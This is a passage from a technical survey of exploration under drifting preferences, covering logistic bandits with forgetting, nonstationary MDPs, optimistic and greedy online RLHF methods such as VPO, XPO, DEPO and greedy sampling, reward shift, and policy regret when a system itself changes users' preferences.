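Yes-or-no answers also make large reward differences hard to estimate. The better response wins 98.2% of comparisons at a difference of 4 and 99.3% at a difference of 5, so a single label does very little to distinguish the two values. The slope of the logistic function at a difference of u is σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), which falls from 0.25 at u = 0 to about 0.018 at u = 4. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.25, a learner therefore needs about 64 labels if the responses are equally good, but about 900 if the difference is 4.

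Drift away from a strong preference is therefore hard to see at first. If the reward difference shrinks from 4 to 3, the better response's win rate falls only from 98.2% to 95.3%, whereas a drop from 1 to 0 lowers it from 73% to 50%.

The curvature constant, c, is the smallest slope that can occur for any allowed weights and features. If θ · z can be as large as B, then 1/c is about e^B + 2, which is about 57 for B = 4 and 1,100 for B = 7. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (Russac, Faury and colleagues, 2020) puts 1/c at about 1,000 for online advertising, where fewer than 1% of people click. Some earlier algorithms start by choosing at random for about 1/c² rounds, which would be about a million here.

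The early bounds for generalized linear bandits are proportional to 1/c, which often overstates the learner's loss. Where the slope is small, an error in the estimated weights barely changes the probability of a yes, so the learner loses little. Russac and colleagues use a property called self-concordance, which limits how fast the slope can change, to reduce the factor 1/c to its cube root. For B = 4, the factor falls from about 57 to 3.8.

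The estimated weights may also lie outside the allowed range. If one response wins its first 20 comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated reward difference grows, and only the penalty term limits the estimate. Drift makes such estimates more likely. Faury and colleagues found that earlier proofs had wrongly assumed that estimates always stay in range. Extending the range by 2 would multiply the curvature factor in the bound by about 7.4. Their algorithm instead moves the estimate back into the range before using it, which was often necessary in their simulation. But this projection is a non-convex optimization problem, and no known method is guaranteed to solve it in a reasonable time.

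### Bounds and computing cost

The method of Russac and colleagues needs no projection, but it still refits the weights to all past labels in every round. Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, avoid both. Their algorithm keeps only the current estimate and a d × d matrix that records how much recent data reveal about each combination of features. In each round, it works as follows:

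1. Multiply the matrix by γ and add a small constant to its diagonal, so that the learner becomes less certain of what it hasn't tested lately.
2. Choose the option with the highest estimated reward plus a margin for uncertainty.
3. Approximate the loss for the new answer by a quadratic function.
4. Move the estimate to reduce this loss, with a penalty on movement that is larger in directions where recent data are plentiful.
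5. Add the information from the new answer to the matrix.

The learner can then discard the answer. Computation per round is of order d³ and memory is of order d², regardless of the number of rounds.

The table compares the bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants other than c. The last column matters because the available responses change with each prompt.

| Method | Kind of change | Order of the bound | Computation per round | Options can vary |
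|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faury and colleagues | Drift | d^(9/10) · V^(1/5) · T^(4/5) / c | No guarantee | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Drift | d^(3/4) · V^(1/4) · T^(3/4) / c^(1/2) | No guarantee | Probably |
| Lee and Oh | Drift | d^(3/4) · V^(1/4) · T^(3/4) / c^(1/2) | Constant | Yes |
| Russac and colleagues | Sudden | d^(2/3) · L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / c^(1/3) | Grows with t | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Sudden | d^(2/3) · L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | No guarantee | Probably |
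| Lee and Oh | Sudden | d^(2/3) · L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / c^(1/3) | Constant | Yes |

MASTER has a better theoretical rate, T^(2/3) for drift and √T for a fixed number of sudden changes, but it requires the same options in every round. Russac and colleagues also reach √T for sudden changes if the best option always leads by some minimum gap, which the learner doesn't need to know. This condition fails when preferences drift gradually enough that the top two options tie before one overtakes the other.

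With ten features, a million rounds, V = 1 and reward differences of up to 4, the bound of Faury and colleagues exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues' bound for drift is about 240,000, and Lee and Oh's is about 280,000. These figures include the factors for the slope but no other constants.

The bounds are much worse for a full-sized reward model. With 4,096 features, d³ is about 69 billion. Lee and Oh's algorithm needs roughly that many operations for each label, and when V = 1, their bound falls below T only after about that many rounds, even without the curvature factor. The methods therefore suit a short list of features better. They also assume that the features stay the same, but retraining a neural reward model usually changes them.

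Lee and Oh ran simulations with five features, 30 new options per round and 5,000 rounds. The weights either rotated once around a circle or reversed their signs halfway through. Their algorithm had the lowest regret in every case, and MASTER's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. The comparison is not entirely even, because Lee and Oh could only approximate the projections that several rival methods require, and MASTER's proof does not cover options that change each round. They also shrank every method's uncertainty margin to a fifth of its theoretical value because the full margins were too cautious in practice.

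All the methods in the table need V or L to choose the best γ. Faury and colleagues suggest running their algorithm with different values of γ and using a version of Exp3 to learn which value earns the most reward. For one-feature options, this keeps the T^(2/3) rate if V is large enough. But with ten features, a million rounds and weights of length up to 4, Exp3 would choose among 66 values over 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, which leaves fewer than two blocks per value on average.

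### Rediscovering a sequence of actions

In the settings discussed so far, a learner could test a rejected option by choosing it. In a conversation with several turns, the learner may have to take several actions in a row before it sees whether a change in preferences has made them worthwhile.

Suppose a tutoring system can either explain a topic at once or ask four diagnostic questions first, and students come to prefer the questions, but the benefit appears only after all four. If the system has settled on explaining at once and departs from this at random in 5% of turns, it will ask all four questions in at most one conversation in 160,000, whereas it would try a one-turn alternative in up to one in 20.

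An optimistic learner can do much better because it plans ahead. If it is uncertain about the reward after the fourth question, it adds a margin to the value of that state, which raises the value of the state after the third question, and so on back to the first turn. As old data lose weight, the margins widen until the learner tries the whole sequence again. Each test still takes a full conversation, and if students have also begun to react differently to the questions, the learner's planned questions may no longer lead to the state it is testing.

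### Changing rewards and changing transitions

Both the rewards and the transitions in a Markov decision process can drift. In a conversation, rewards change if users come to value different answers, and transitions change if users react differently, for example by asking more follow-up questions.

When Wei and Luo apply MASTER to tasks with H steps per episode, they multiply changes in reward by H and changes in the next-state probabilities by H². A change in one step's reward affects only that step, while a change in its next-state probabilities can affect the rewards of all later steps. With ten steps, a change of 0.1 in the next-state probabilities adds as much to V as a change of 1 in a reward.

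V then combines both kinds of change. Among the best earlier rates, Wei and Luo list those of Mao and colleagues (2021) for episodic tasks and of Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) for tasks that continue without a restart. For episodic tasks in which states share features, they list a result by Touati and Vincent (2020), who also found the flaw in the linear-bandit proofs. T counts episodes in episodic tasks and single steps in continuing ones.

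| Task | Method | Order of the bound | What it must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic, separate states | Mao and colleagues | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T | V |
| Episodic, shared features | Touati and Vincent | V^(1/4) · T^(3/4) + √T | V |
| Episodic, either kind | MASTER | The lower of √((L + 1)T) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T | Neither L nor V |
| Continuing | Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu | V^(1/4) · T^(3/4) + √T | V |
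| Continuing | Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu | V^(1/4) · T^(3/4) + T^(3/4) | Neither L nor V |
| Continuing | MASTER | The lower of √((L + 1)T) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T | Maximum diameter |

The diameter of a continuing task is the average time it takes to get from one state to another by the fastest route, measured for the pair of states where this takes longest. When the diameter is large, a learner needs more time to return to a state and check it. If MASTER isn't given the maximum diameter over the run, its bound has an extra term of order T^(3/4), unless it is given L or V instead.

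With a million rounds and V = 1, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, but these rates leave out the size of the task. Even when nothing changes, the algorithm that MASTER uses for separate states has a bound of order √(H⁵ · N · A · T) for H steps, N states, A actions and T episodes. With ten steps, 100 states, ten actions and a million episodes, this equals 10 million, which is also the most any learner can lose if each step's reward is at most 1. The doubts about MASTER's proof and its detection thresholds also apply here.

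Discounting also works when transition probabilities drift. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, assume that these probabilities are a weighted combination of known functions, with weights that change over time. Their method's regret is at most of order H · d · V^(1/4) · T^(3/4), where V covers the weights for both rewards and transitions. An earlier method already had this rate, and the lower bound for such tasks grows only as T^(2/3). They also give the first dynamic regret bound for transitions that follow a multinomial logit model, which extends the logistic model to more than two outcomes and guarantees valid probabilities. This bound has the same rate but includes a curvature factor like 1/c.

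### Comparisons that affect what comes next

All the results in the table above assume that the learner sees numerical rewards. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) replaces these rewards with comparisons. At each step, the learner shows the user a pair of options and sees only which one the user prefers. The pair also influences the next state, as when the items on a recommendation page affect what the user looks for next. Each state has its own table of preference probabilities. An adversary chooses the tables for all episodes in advance, and they can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The transition probabilities stay the same.

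The researchers measure loss by Borda scores, so they don't need to assume that rankings are consistent. They can allow unlimited change in preferences because they compare the learner with the best fixed policy over all episodes. Regret against this benchmark, called static regret, can be zero even for a policy that is wrong half the time, so the guarantee doesn't show that the learner tracks preference drift.

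With K options, N states and H steps per episode, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee over T episodes is of order

(H³ · N · K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors, if it knows the transition probabilities. For ten steps, 100 states, ten options and a million episodes, this is about a million, compared with a maximum possible loss of 10 million.

If the pair did not affect the next state, the rate would be lower by a factor of H^(1/3), which is about 2.2 for ten steps. The lower-bound proof uses a task in which the comparisons that reveal the Borda winner also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode, so exploring at one step lowers rewards at all later steps.

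The algorithm that achieves this rate compares a uniformly random pair in a fixed share of its visits to each state. Because every option has the same chance of appearing, these comparisons give unbiased estimates of all the Borda scores. In the remaining visits, the algorithm chooses whole pairs instead of drawing the two options separately. For example, if a policy shows option 1 twice half the time and option 2 twice the other half, separate draws would show one of each in half of the visits, which could lead to different states.

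If the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, the bound increases by about H · N · K · √T. In the example, this term is 10 million, ten times the main term. It grows more slowly than T^(2/3), but the main term would match it only after about a trillion episodes.

The algorithm also needs a judgment at every step, whereas many methods for learning from preferences compare whole sequences of actions, such as entire conversations. Tsuchiya and colleagues note that neither problem reduces directly to the other.

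## Exploration in fine-tuning language models from human feedback

The algorithms so far keep a record for each option, pair or feature. A language model can write far more responses than anyone could list, so exploration has to work through the model's own probabilities. Online RLHF repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Produce two responses, either both from the current model or one from it and one from another model.
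3. Ask a rater which response is better.
4. Refit the reward model to all labels so far and update the language model, or do both in one step with DPO.

Developers usually collect many labels before each update. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) proves a regret bound of order √T over T updates for one method, and collecting k labels per update divides this bound by √k. The regret in each round is usually the gap between the best model's score and the current model's on the KL-penalized objective.

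If developers do nothing more, the model explores only when it happens to produce a response it doesn't favor. With a weak penalty, this is rare. In the earlier example of a 70–30 preference and β = 0.1, only about one pair in 2,400 contained both responses.

### An optimistic term in the DPO loss

Three methods introduced in 2024 add optimism to this cycle: value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), exploratory preference optimization (XPO) and self-exploring language models (SELM). *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes VPO's objective in terms of rewards. Among the reward functions that fit the labels well, the objective favors those under which the best possible model would score far higher than a fixed "calibration policy", π_cal.

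Substituting DPO's formula for the reward turns this into an objective for the language model itself:

maximize Σ log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]) − αβ · average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The first term sums over all labels so far, where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other one. This term is ordinary DPO, and it raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The second term averages over prompts x and responses y drawn from π_cal, and its minus sign lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy is likely to produce. That probability moves mostly to responses that the labels barely constrain, since moving it elsewhere would worsen the fit. The number α sets the strength of the optimism, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, as before.

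Suppose the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, π_cal always produces A, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Many labels show that A and B are equally good, but nobody has compared C with anything, so the labels fit any reward for C. With the optimistic term, the estimated reward is 1 for C and 0 for A and B, so with β = 0.5 the next model produces C 79% of the time. If raters dislike C, its estimated reward falls and the model returns to A and B.

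According to Li and Yan, XPO and SELM amount to using the reference model as π_cal. The last term then equals αβ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), while the usual penalty contains KL(π ‖ π_ref). The objective therefore keeps the model close to π_ref while pushing it away from the responses π_ref produces most often.

### Randomness and the choice of pair

Randomized exploration applies Thompson sampling to reward models. A developer could train ten reward models on different random subsets of the labels, pick one at random for each prompt, and show raters the response it scores highest. If three of the ten models score the same response highest, that response has a 30% chance of being shown. As more labels show which response raters prefer, more of the models score that response highest, and exploration declines.

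Another approach is to leave the main model alone and explore through the second response. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a separate "enhancer" model for this and proves regret of order √T. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, has a similar design. The enhancer's responses should differ from the previous model's in ways that past comparisons have not covered. If z is the average difference in features between the two models' responses, the enhancer maximizes

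zᵀ M⁻¹ z, where M = λI + the sum of zₛzₛᵀ over past comparisons.

Here zₛ is the feature difference in comparison s, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose λ = 1 and raters have compared 99 pairs that differ by one unit of detail, but none that differ in politeness. A one-unit difference in detail then scores 1/100, while a one-unit difference in politeness scores 1, so the enhancer favors responses that differ in politeness.

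Jia's main model, by contrast, is cautious in that it maximizes its advantage over the previous model under the least favorable reward function that still fits the labels. With d features, regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T/c, up to logarithmic factors, where c is the curvature constant from the logistic model. No learner can guarantee a lower order than d√T.

The choice of prompts also matters. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Das and colleagues that a learner may fail to improve, however many labels it collects, if it picks prompts uniformly at random. The paper's own method for a deployed system processes each label once, then discards it, and has regret of order d√(T/c). This method resembles Lee and Oh's algorithm for drifting weights but has no discount factor, because it assumes that the weights are constant.

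### When optimism compares the wrong responses

Optimistic methods can fail for a very long time if they choose the wrong pairs for raters to compare. Li and Yan prove this for VPO using an example with three options and no prompts. Option 1 has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. The reference model produces all three equally often, and the calibration policy mostly produces option 1.

VPO draws both responses from the current model. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include option 1. The labels then provide no information about how options 2 and 3 compare with option 1, and the optimistic term gives options 2 and 3 the highest possible advantage over option 1. The next model therefore produces almost nothing but options 2 and 3. Raters compare these two with each other, which leaves their advantage over option 1 as uncertain as before, so the same thing happens in the next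 round.

With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 1/2 per round for ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the learner considers possible. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan report that β = 0.02 is a good value in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF. With that β and the same r_max, the loss lasts about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. The result holds for any positive α, so a weaker bonus doesn't help.

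The example depends on an unlucky start. If the learner collected ten pairs before its first update, the chance of missing option 1 would fall from 4/9 to about 0.03%. But real prompts may have good responses that the reference model almost never produces, and even a large first batch could miss those.

An obvious fix is to draw one response from the current model and the other from the calibration policy. Li and Yan say that XPO and SELM do this, and show that it fails when the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model produces option 1 in all but two of 10,000 cases, and options 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 0, 10 and 8. Nearly every comparison is then between option 1 and one of the other two, and option 1 loses. The raters' answers never show whether option 2 or option 3 is better, so the model produces both equally often. With β = 0.1, the resulting loss is about 0.93 per round.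 Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the loss stays at or above 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds.

The remedy replaces the fixed calibration policy with the latest model, and raters compare a response from the new model with one from its predecessor. In the first example, the learner has seen only options 2 and 3, so its calibration policy is now a model that favors those two. The optimistic term therefore raises option 1, and the next comparison is probably the one the learner needed, between option 1 and one of the others.

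The regret of this method is at most of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), times a polynomial in the number of options, the highest reward r_max and log T. The exponent of T is 0.505 for β = 0.02 and 0.67 for β = 1. VPO, XPO and SELM have bounds of order √T, but with factors that are exponential in r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that a learner can avoid these factors only if its regret grows faster than √T.

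The new bound covers a list of separate options without prompts, and it grows with the square of the number of options. Even with β = 0 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for 100 options falls below T only after more than 100 million rounds. For language models, the result is mainly useful as a principle for choosing pairs.

### A bonus based on past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine the DPO loss with a measure of how well past comparisons cover each pair. Their method, DEPO, adds the following term to the DPO objective:

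α · Σ σ(β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] + b(x, y, y′)), where b = γ · √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z).

The sum runs over past comparisons, and y′ is the second model's response in each pair. The matrix M is the same as in Jia's method, and γ is a scale factor. In the example with 99 comparisons of detail, b is ten times as large for a difference in politeness as for an equal difference in detail. The features come from a frozen copy of the starting model. Zhang and colleagues average its internal activations over the response and compress them to 512 numbers.

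The term raises the probability of y′, and its effect is strongest when the expression inside σ is close to zero. If training has made y′ much less likely, a positive b moves the expression back toward zero and strengthens the effect. DEPO can therefore recover responses that training made unlikely based on little evidence.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three iterations, using a reward model instead of human raters. They also trained a coding model, treating the program that passed more tests as the preferred one. The table shows results in percent after the third iteration. POPO is an earlier method whose bonus has the same form but omits b.

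| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, narrow domain | Win rate, general prompts | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 91.2 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 91.6 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 92.8 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO leads in every column, but its lead over the next-best method is at most 1.5 points except on easy and medium coding problems. The two win rates come from the same reward model that supplied the training labels. On general prompts, DEPO's average reward was 0.66, against 0.64 for XPO. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same DEPO configuration reached only 0.21, so a gap as small as 0.02 may be noise.

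It is also unclear how much b contributes. Zhang and colleagues rescale it each round so that a typical value is about 0.02. A shift of that size inside σ changes the pull of a typical response by at most about 2%, which seems a small change to produce a four-point gain on coding problems.

The choice of pair made a clearer difference. The average reward was 0.21 when both responses came from the current model and −2.63 when one came from the previous model and the other from the reference model. This fits Li and Yan's second example, in which the learner learns little from comparisons with a weak reference model. Zhang and colleagues did not test Li and Yan's own pairing of each model with its predecessor.

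The theoretical case for DEPO is weaker than it looks. Without further conditions, its regret is of order d√T, with a factor that is exponential in the size of the rewards. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space to a degree g, the regret from exploration is of order √(dT/g) + √d/g². But Zhang and colleagues assume that feature differences have length at most 1, so g can't exceed 1/d. The first term is therefore at least d√T, and the condition doesn't improve the order of the bound.

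### When greedy sampling is enough

With a KL penalty, the learner may need no optimism at all. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that draws one response from the current model and one from the reference model, fits a reward model to all labels, and adopts the model that is best under those estimates. It adds no bonus. With fixed preferences, its regret over T rounds is of order

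exp(1/β) · D · log(NT),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D measures how varied they are.

The penalty explains why this result does not contradict the report's first example, in which a greedy learner tried an option once and never returned to it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best model under any estimates gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under π_ref, so a response can become rare but the learner never drops it.

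The penalty also keeps the loss from small errors low, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref, their rewards differ by 0.85, and β = 1. A learner that overestimates the difference by 0.1 loses about 0.001 per round, and one that overestimates it by 0.2 loses about 0.004. The error after t labels is typically about 1/√t, so the loss in round t is about 1/t, and the total loss over T rounds is about log T.

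The result assumes that the true preferences are among the candidates. The loss also counts only the current model's response, so showing raters a poor response from π_ref does not add to it. This is reasonable when developers pay raters to label data, but less so when both responses go to users.

The main limit is the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.02. In simulations by Wu and colleagues with β = 1, six options and five features, greedy sampling did nearly as well as optimism, with slightly higher regret in long runs. These simulations did not test the much weaker penalties that developers use for language models.

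The two lines of work therefore conflict less than they appear to. For β = 0.1 and rewards up to 1, VPO could fail for 11,000 rounds, and the greedy bound includes a factor of 22,000. Both numbers come from exp(1/β), which measures how rare a response can become under the penalty. When the penalty is strong, the reference model supplies enough variety that a bonus adds little, but when it is weak, neither guarantee is useful over a realistic number of rounds.

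Similar fast rates hold for penalties other than the KL divergence. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves one for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The result allows preferences that form cycles but assumes that the comparisons cover all features. With d features and T rounds, greedy regret is then at most of order d⁴(log T)²/β or d²√T, whichever is lower. For ten features, a million rounds and β = 1, the first is about 1.9 million and the second is 100,000, so the fast rate matters only in much longer runs.

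### Assumptions that drift breaks

The table compares the methods for fixed preferences, leaving out logarithmic factors except where they are the main term.

| Method | Pair shown to raters | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | Both from the current model | √T, with a factor exponential in r_max/β |
| XPO, SELM | Current model and reference model | √T, with a factor exponential in r_max/β |
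| Li and Yan | Current model and its predecessor | T^((β+1)/(β+2)) |
| Jia | Enhancer and previous model | d√T/c |
| DEPO | Current model and a second model | d√T, with a factor exponential in the reward size |
| Greedy (Wu and colleagues) | Current model and reference model | exp(1/β) · log T |

Every bound assumes one fixed reward function or preference table and compares the learner with one fixed model. If preferences drift, the proofs no longer apply, and a fixed model is the wrong benchmark. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time in the first half of a run and 30% in the second, and the reference model π_ref produces A and B equally often. A and B then have equal average rewards over the run, so the best fixed model is π_ref, which matches the raters' preference in neither half.

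The experiments described above all use fixed preferences, so what follows about drift is inference from the formulas.

All seven methods fit their estimates to pooled labels. If preferences reversed after 10,000 labels, as in the earlier example, the estimate would keep favoring the old preference until new labels outnumbered old ones. Optimism wouldn't correct this, because it is limited to reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well, and old labels count as much as new ones.

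Jia's method shows how strong this effect could be. It includes only reward functions whose log-likelihood on n labels is within about d · log(n/δ) of the best fit, ignoring constants, where δ is the allowed probability of error. With ten features (d = 10) and δ = 1%, it would take about 215,000 new labels after the reversal for the correct reward difference to qualify again. Until then, the model's caution would cover only reward functions in a set that excludes the correct one.

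A separate problem is that bonuses that shrink as data accumulate do not grow again as the data age. With λ = 1, after 10,000 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of detail, the uncertainty √(zᵀM⁻¹z) for such a difference is 0.01, however long ago raters gave those labels. A learner that had stopped producing detailed responses would therefore have little reason to test them again. If every round from the start multiplied the weight of earlier comparisons in M by 0.999, as in the algorithms for drifting logistic bandits, the uncertainty would rise to about 0.36 after 5,000 rounds without such comparisons.

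DEPO is a partial exception. It rescales its bonus to keep the typical size constant, so the bonus wouldn't fade overall. But M never discounts old comparisons, so the bonus would still favor features that raters have rarely compared over features they compared often but long ago. Li and Yan's method increases α over time, roughly as √t for small β. The number of labels grows as t, so the bonus still loses influence relative to the data.

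Greedy sampling might cope with drift better than sampling both responses from the current model, because it draws one response in every pair from the reference model. In the 70–30 example with β = 0.1, about half of all pairs would contain both A and B, compared with one in 2,400 when both responses come from the current model. If raters came to prefer B, new labels would reflect the change immediately. A learner that pools all its data would still respond slowly. A window of the latest 1,000 rounds would hold about 500 comparisons of A and B, whereas it would usually hold none if both responses came from the current model. With greedy sampling and this window, the estimate would switch to favoring B after about 500 rounds. This advantage disappears for responses that the reference model rarely produces.

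A method would therefore have to combine forgetting with exploration, as the bandit algorithms do. Son and colleagues add forgetting to DPO, but their method learns from a fixed dataset and can't request new comparisons. No published theorem appears to bound the dynamic regret of online RLHF with a KL penalty. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) proves such bounds for reinforcement learning in changing environments, but not for learning from comparisons.

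### Preferences that change on a schedule

One theorem for language models does allow preferences to vary over time, though in a narrow sense. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, divide the score for a pair of responses into two parts. One is an ordinary difference in rewards, which ranks all responses. The other captures cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They train the language model against a score that shifts from ranking toward cycles:

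score in round t = (1 + λ/√t) · ranking part + (1 − λ/√t) · cyclic part.

The setting λ controls the size of the shift. With λ = 1, the cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.5 in the fourth and 0.9 in the hundredth. The developers choose this schedule so that the model learns general quality before finer distinctions, not to represent raters who change their minds.

The theorem compares the average of the models from all T rounds with the Nash equilibrium of the final preferences, a model that no other model beats more than half the time. It bounds the gap between the best opponent's win rate and loss rate against this average. If the best opponent wins 55% of the time, the gap is ten percentage points. The gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

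This bound uses a fixed benchmark, so it is not a dynamic regret bound. The proof also requires the scores to converge quickly enough that the largest difference between the current score and the final one, averaged over all rounds, shrinks as 1/√T. In a run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, a reversal in round 100 would meet this condition, but one in round 5,000 would not. Steady drift would also violate it.

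In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the schedule raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 43.0% to 44.75% with a small preference model. With a larger preference model, it lowered the score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 8.42 to 8.14 in the second iteration. Both tests used GPT models as judges.

### Errors from a changing model

A reward model can become less accurate during training even if raters' preferences stay the same, because the language model begins to write responses unlike those that raters judged to train the reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyzes this case. It uses the term "reward shift", although the true reward in its theory is fixed.

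Their bound on the resulting error in a model's average reward is

C · √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution).

The factor C measures how far the new responses have moved from the training data. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability in the training data. Suppose there are only two responses, and one made up 1% of the training data but makes up half of the new model's output. Then C is about 5, so a typical error of 0.05 on the training data could become an error of 0.25 in the new model's average reward. A change in the prompts multiplies C further.

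The KL penalty limits both this error and the need for exploration. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the best model under any reward estimates gives each response at most exp(1/β) times its probability under π_ref. If the training data came from π_ref and the prompts haven't changed, C is therefore at most exp(1/(2β)), which is about 1.6 for β = 1 and about 150 for β = 0.1.

Reward shift and preference drift need different remedies. When only the language model has changed, the old labels are still correct, so the developer can keep them and needs to add labels on the new responses. When preferences have drifted, the old labels are misleading. The developer can tell the two cases apart by asking raters to relabel a sample of old pairs.

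## Preferences that the system itself changes

A learner can cause preferences to drift through its own choices. People tire of a song they hear every day, and they may stop trusting a site that shows them clickbait. The regret bounds for drifting preferences assume that the drift would have happened whatever the learner chose. When the learner causes the drift, the usual benchmarks are misleading, because the choices they compare the learner's against would have produced different preferences.

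### Regret against a history that never happened

Suppose a news app chooses each day between a plain headline and a sensational one. The sensational headline always scores 0.1 more on the day, but readers who saw one the day before trust the app less:

| | Plain today | Sensational today |
|---|---|---|
| Plain yesterday | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sensational yesterday | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In this example, the app that earns less has lower regret by both measures. An app that always chooses the sensational headline earns 0.5 per day, and its static and dynamic regret are both zero because a plain headline would have earned only 0.4 from its distrustful readers on any given day. An app that always chooses the plain headline earns 0.8 per day, but its static and dynamic regret are both 0.1 per day because a sensational headline would have earned 0.9 on any given day.

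Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to an impossible comparison. The benchmark makes its own choices, while people go on reacting to the learner's choices. Policy regret corrects this by letting people react to the benchmark instead. If f(t; c(1), …, c(t)) is the reward in round t after the choices c(1) to c(t), then

static regret = max over k of Σ f(t; c(1), …, c(t − 1), k) − Σ f(t; c(1), …, c(t)),

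policy regret = max over k of Σ f(t; k, …, k) − Σ f(t; c(1), …, c(t)).

Policy regret and static regret are equal if past choices don't affect rewards. In the example, leaving out the first day, the sensational app has policy regret of 0.3 per day and the plain app has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low static regret. The plain app is a case where it doesn't, because its static regret is not low.

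A learner can even lower its static regret by making every option worse. Suppose that choosing one particular option makes every option earn nothing in the next round. A learner that keeps choosing this option has almost no static regret, because after the first round the alternatives earn nothing either.

### What bounded memory restores

If people can react to everything a learner has done, no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who knows how the learner makes its first choice. With K options, there is at least one that the learner picks first with probability 1/K or more. The opponent selects such an option and sets all later rewards to 0 if the learner started with it and to 1 otherwise. For two options and 10,000 rounds, the expected policy regret is at least about 5,000. Static regret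 is zero, because all options earn the same within each round. Exploration can't help, because the first choice determines all later rewards and the learner makes it without any data.

This proof assumes that people never forget a first impression. If rewards depend only on the current choice and the previous m choices, a learner can recover. Arora and colleagues use mini-batches, in which the learner keeps to one option for τ rounds, averages the rewards and treats the average as the result of a single round. In the headline example, m is 1, and one-day tests favor the sensational headline. Ten-day tests correctly favor the plain one, since ten plain headlines after a sensational one average a reward of 0.76, compared with 0.54 for ten sensational headlines after a plain one.

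If an algorithm's static regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of its mini-batched version is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term grows with τ because longer batches leave fewer separate tests. The second term comes from the m rounds at the start of each batch in which people are still reacting to the previous option. For Exp3, the best τ is of order T^(1/3), which gives a bound of about (m + 1) · (7K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With two options, 10,000 rounds and m = 1, the batches are ten rounds long and the bound is about 2,000, compared with about 310 for Exp3's static regret.

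Preferences can respond to the system and also drift for other reasons. Batching Exp3.S bounds the loss relative to a benchmark that switches options up to s times. For a single switch, the bound in the same example is about 4,800, nearly half of the largest possible loss.

### A rater who tires of repetition

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model a person who tires of an option when it is repeated and recovers when it is not. Each option has a satiation level s, which starts at 0. From one round to the next it changes to

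γ · (s + 1) if the learner showed the option, and γ · s if it did not,

where γ is below 1. Showing the option earns b − λs, where b is its reward when fresh and λ is the strength of the effect. The full model adds random noise to s.

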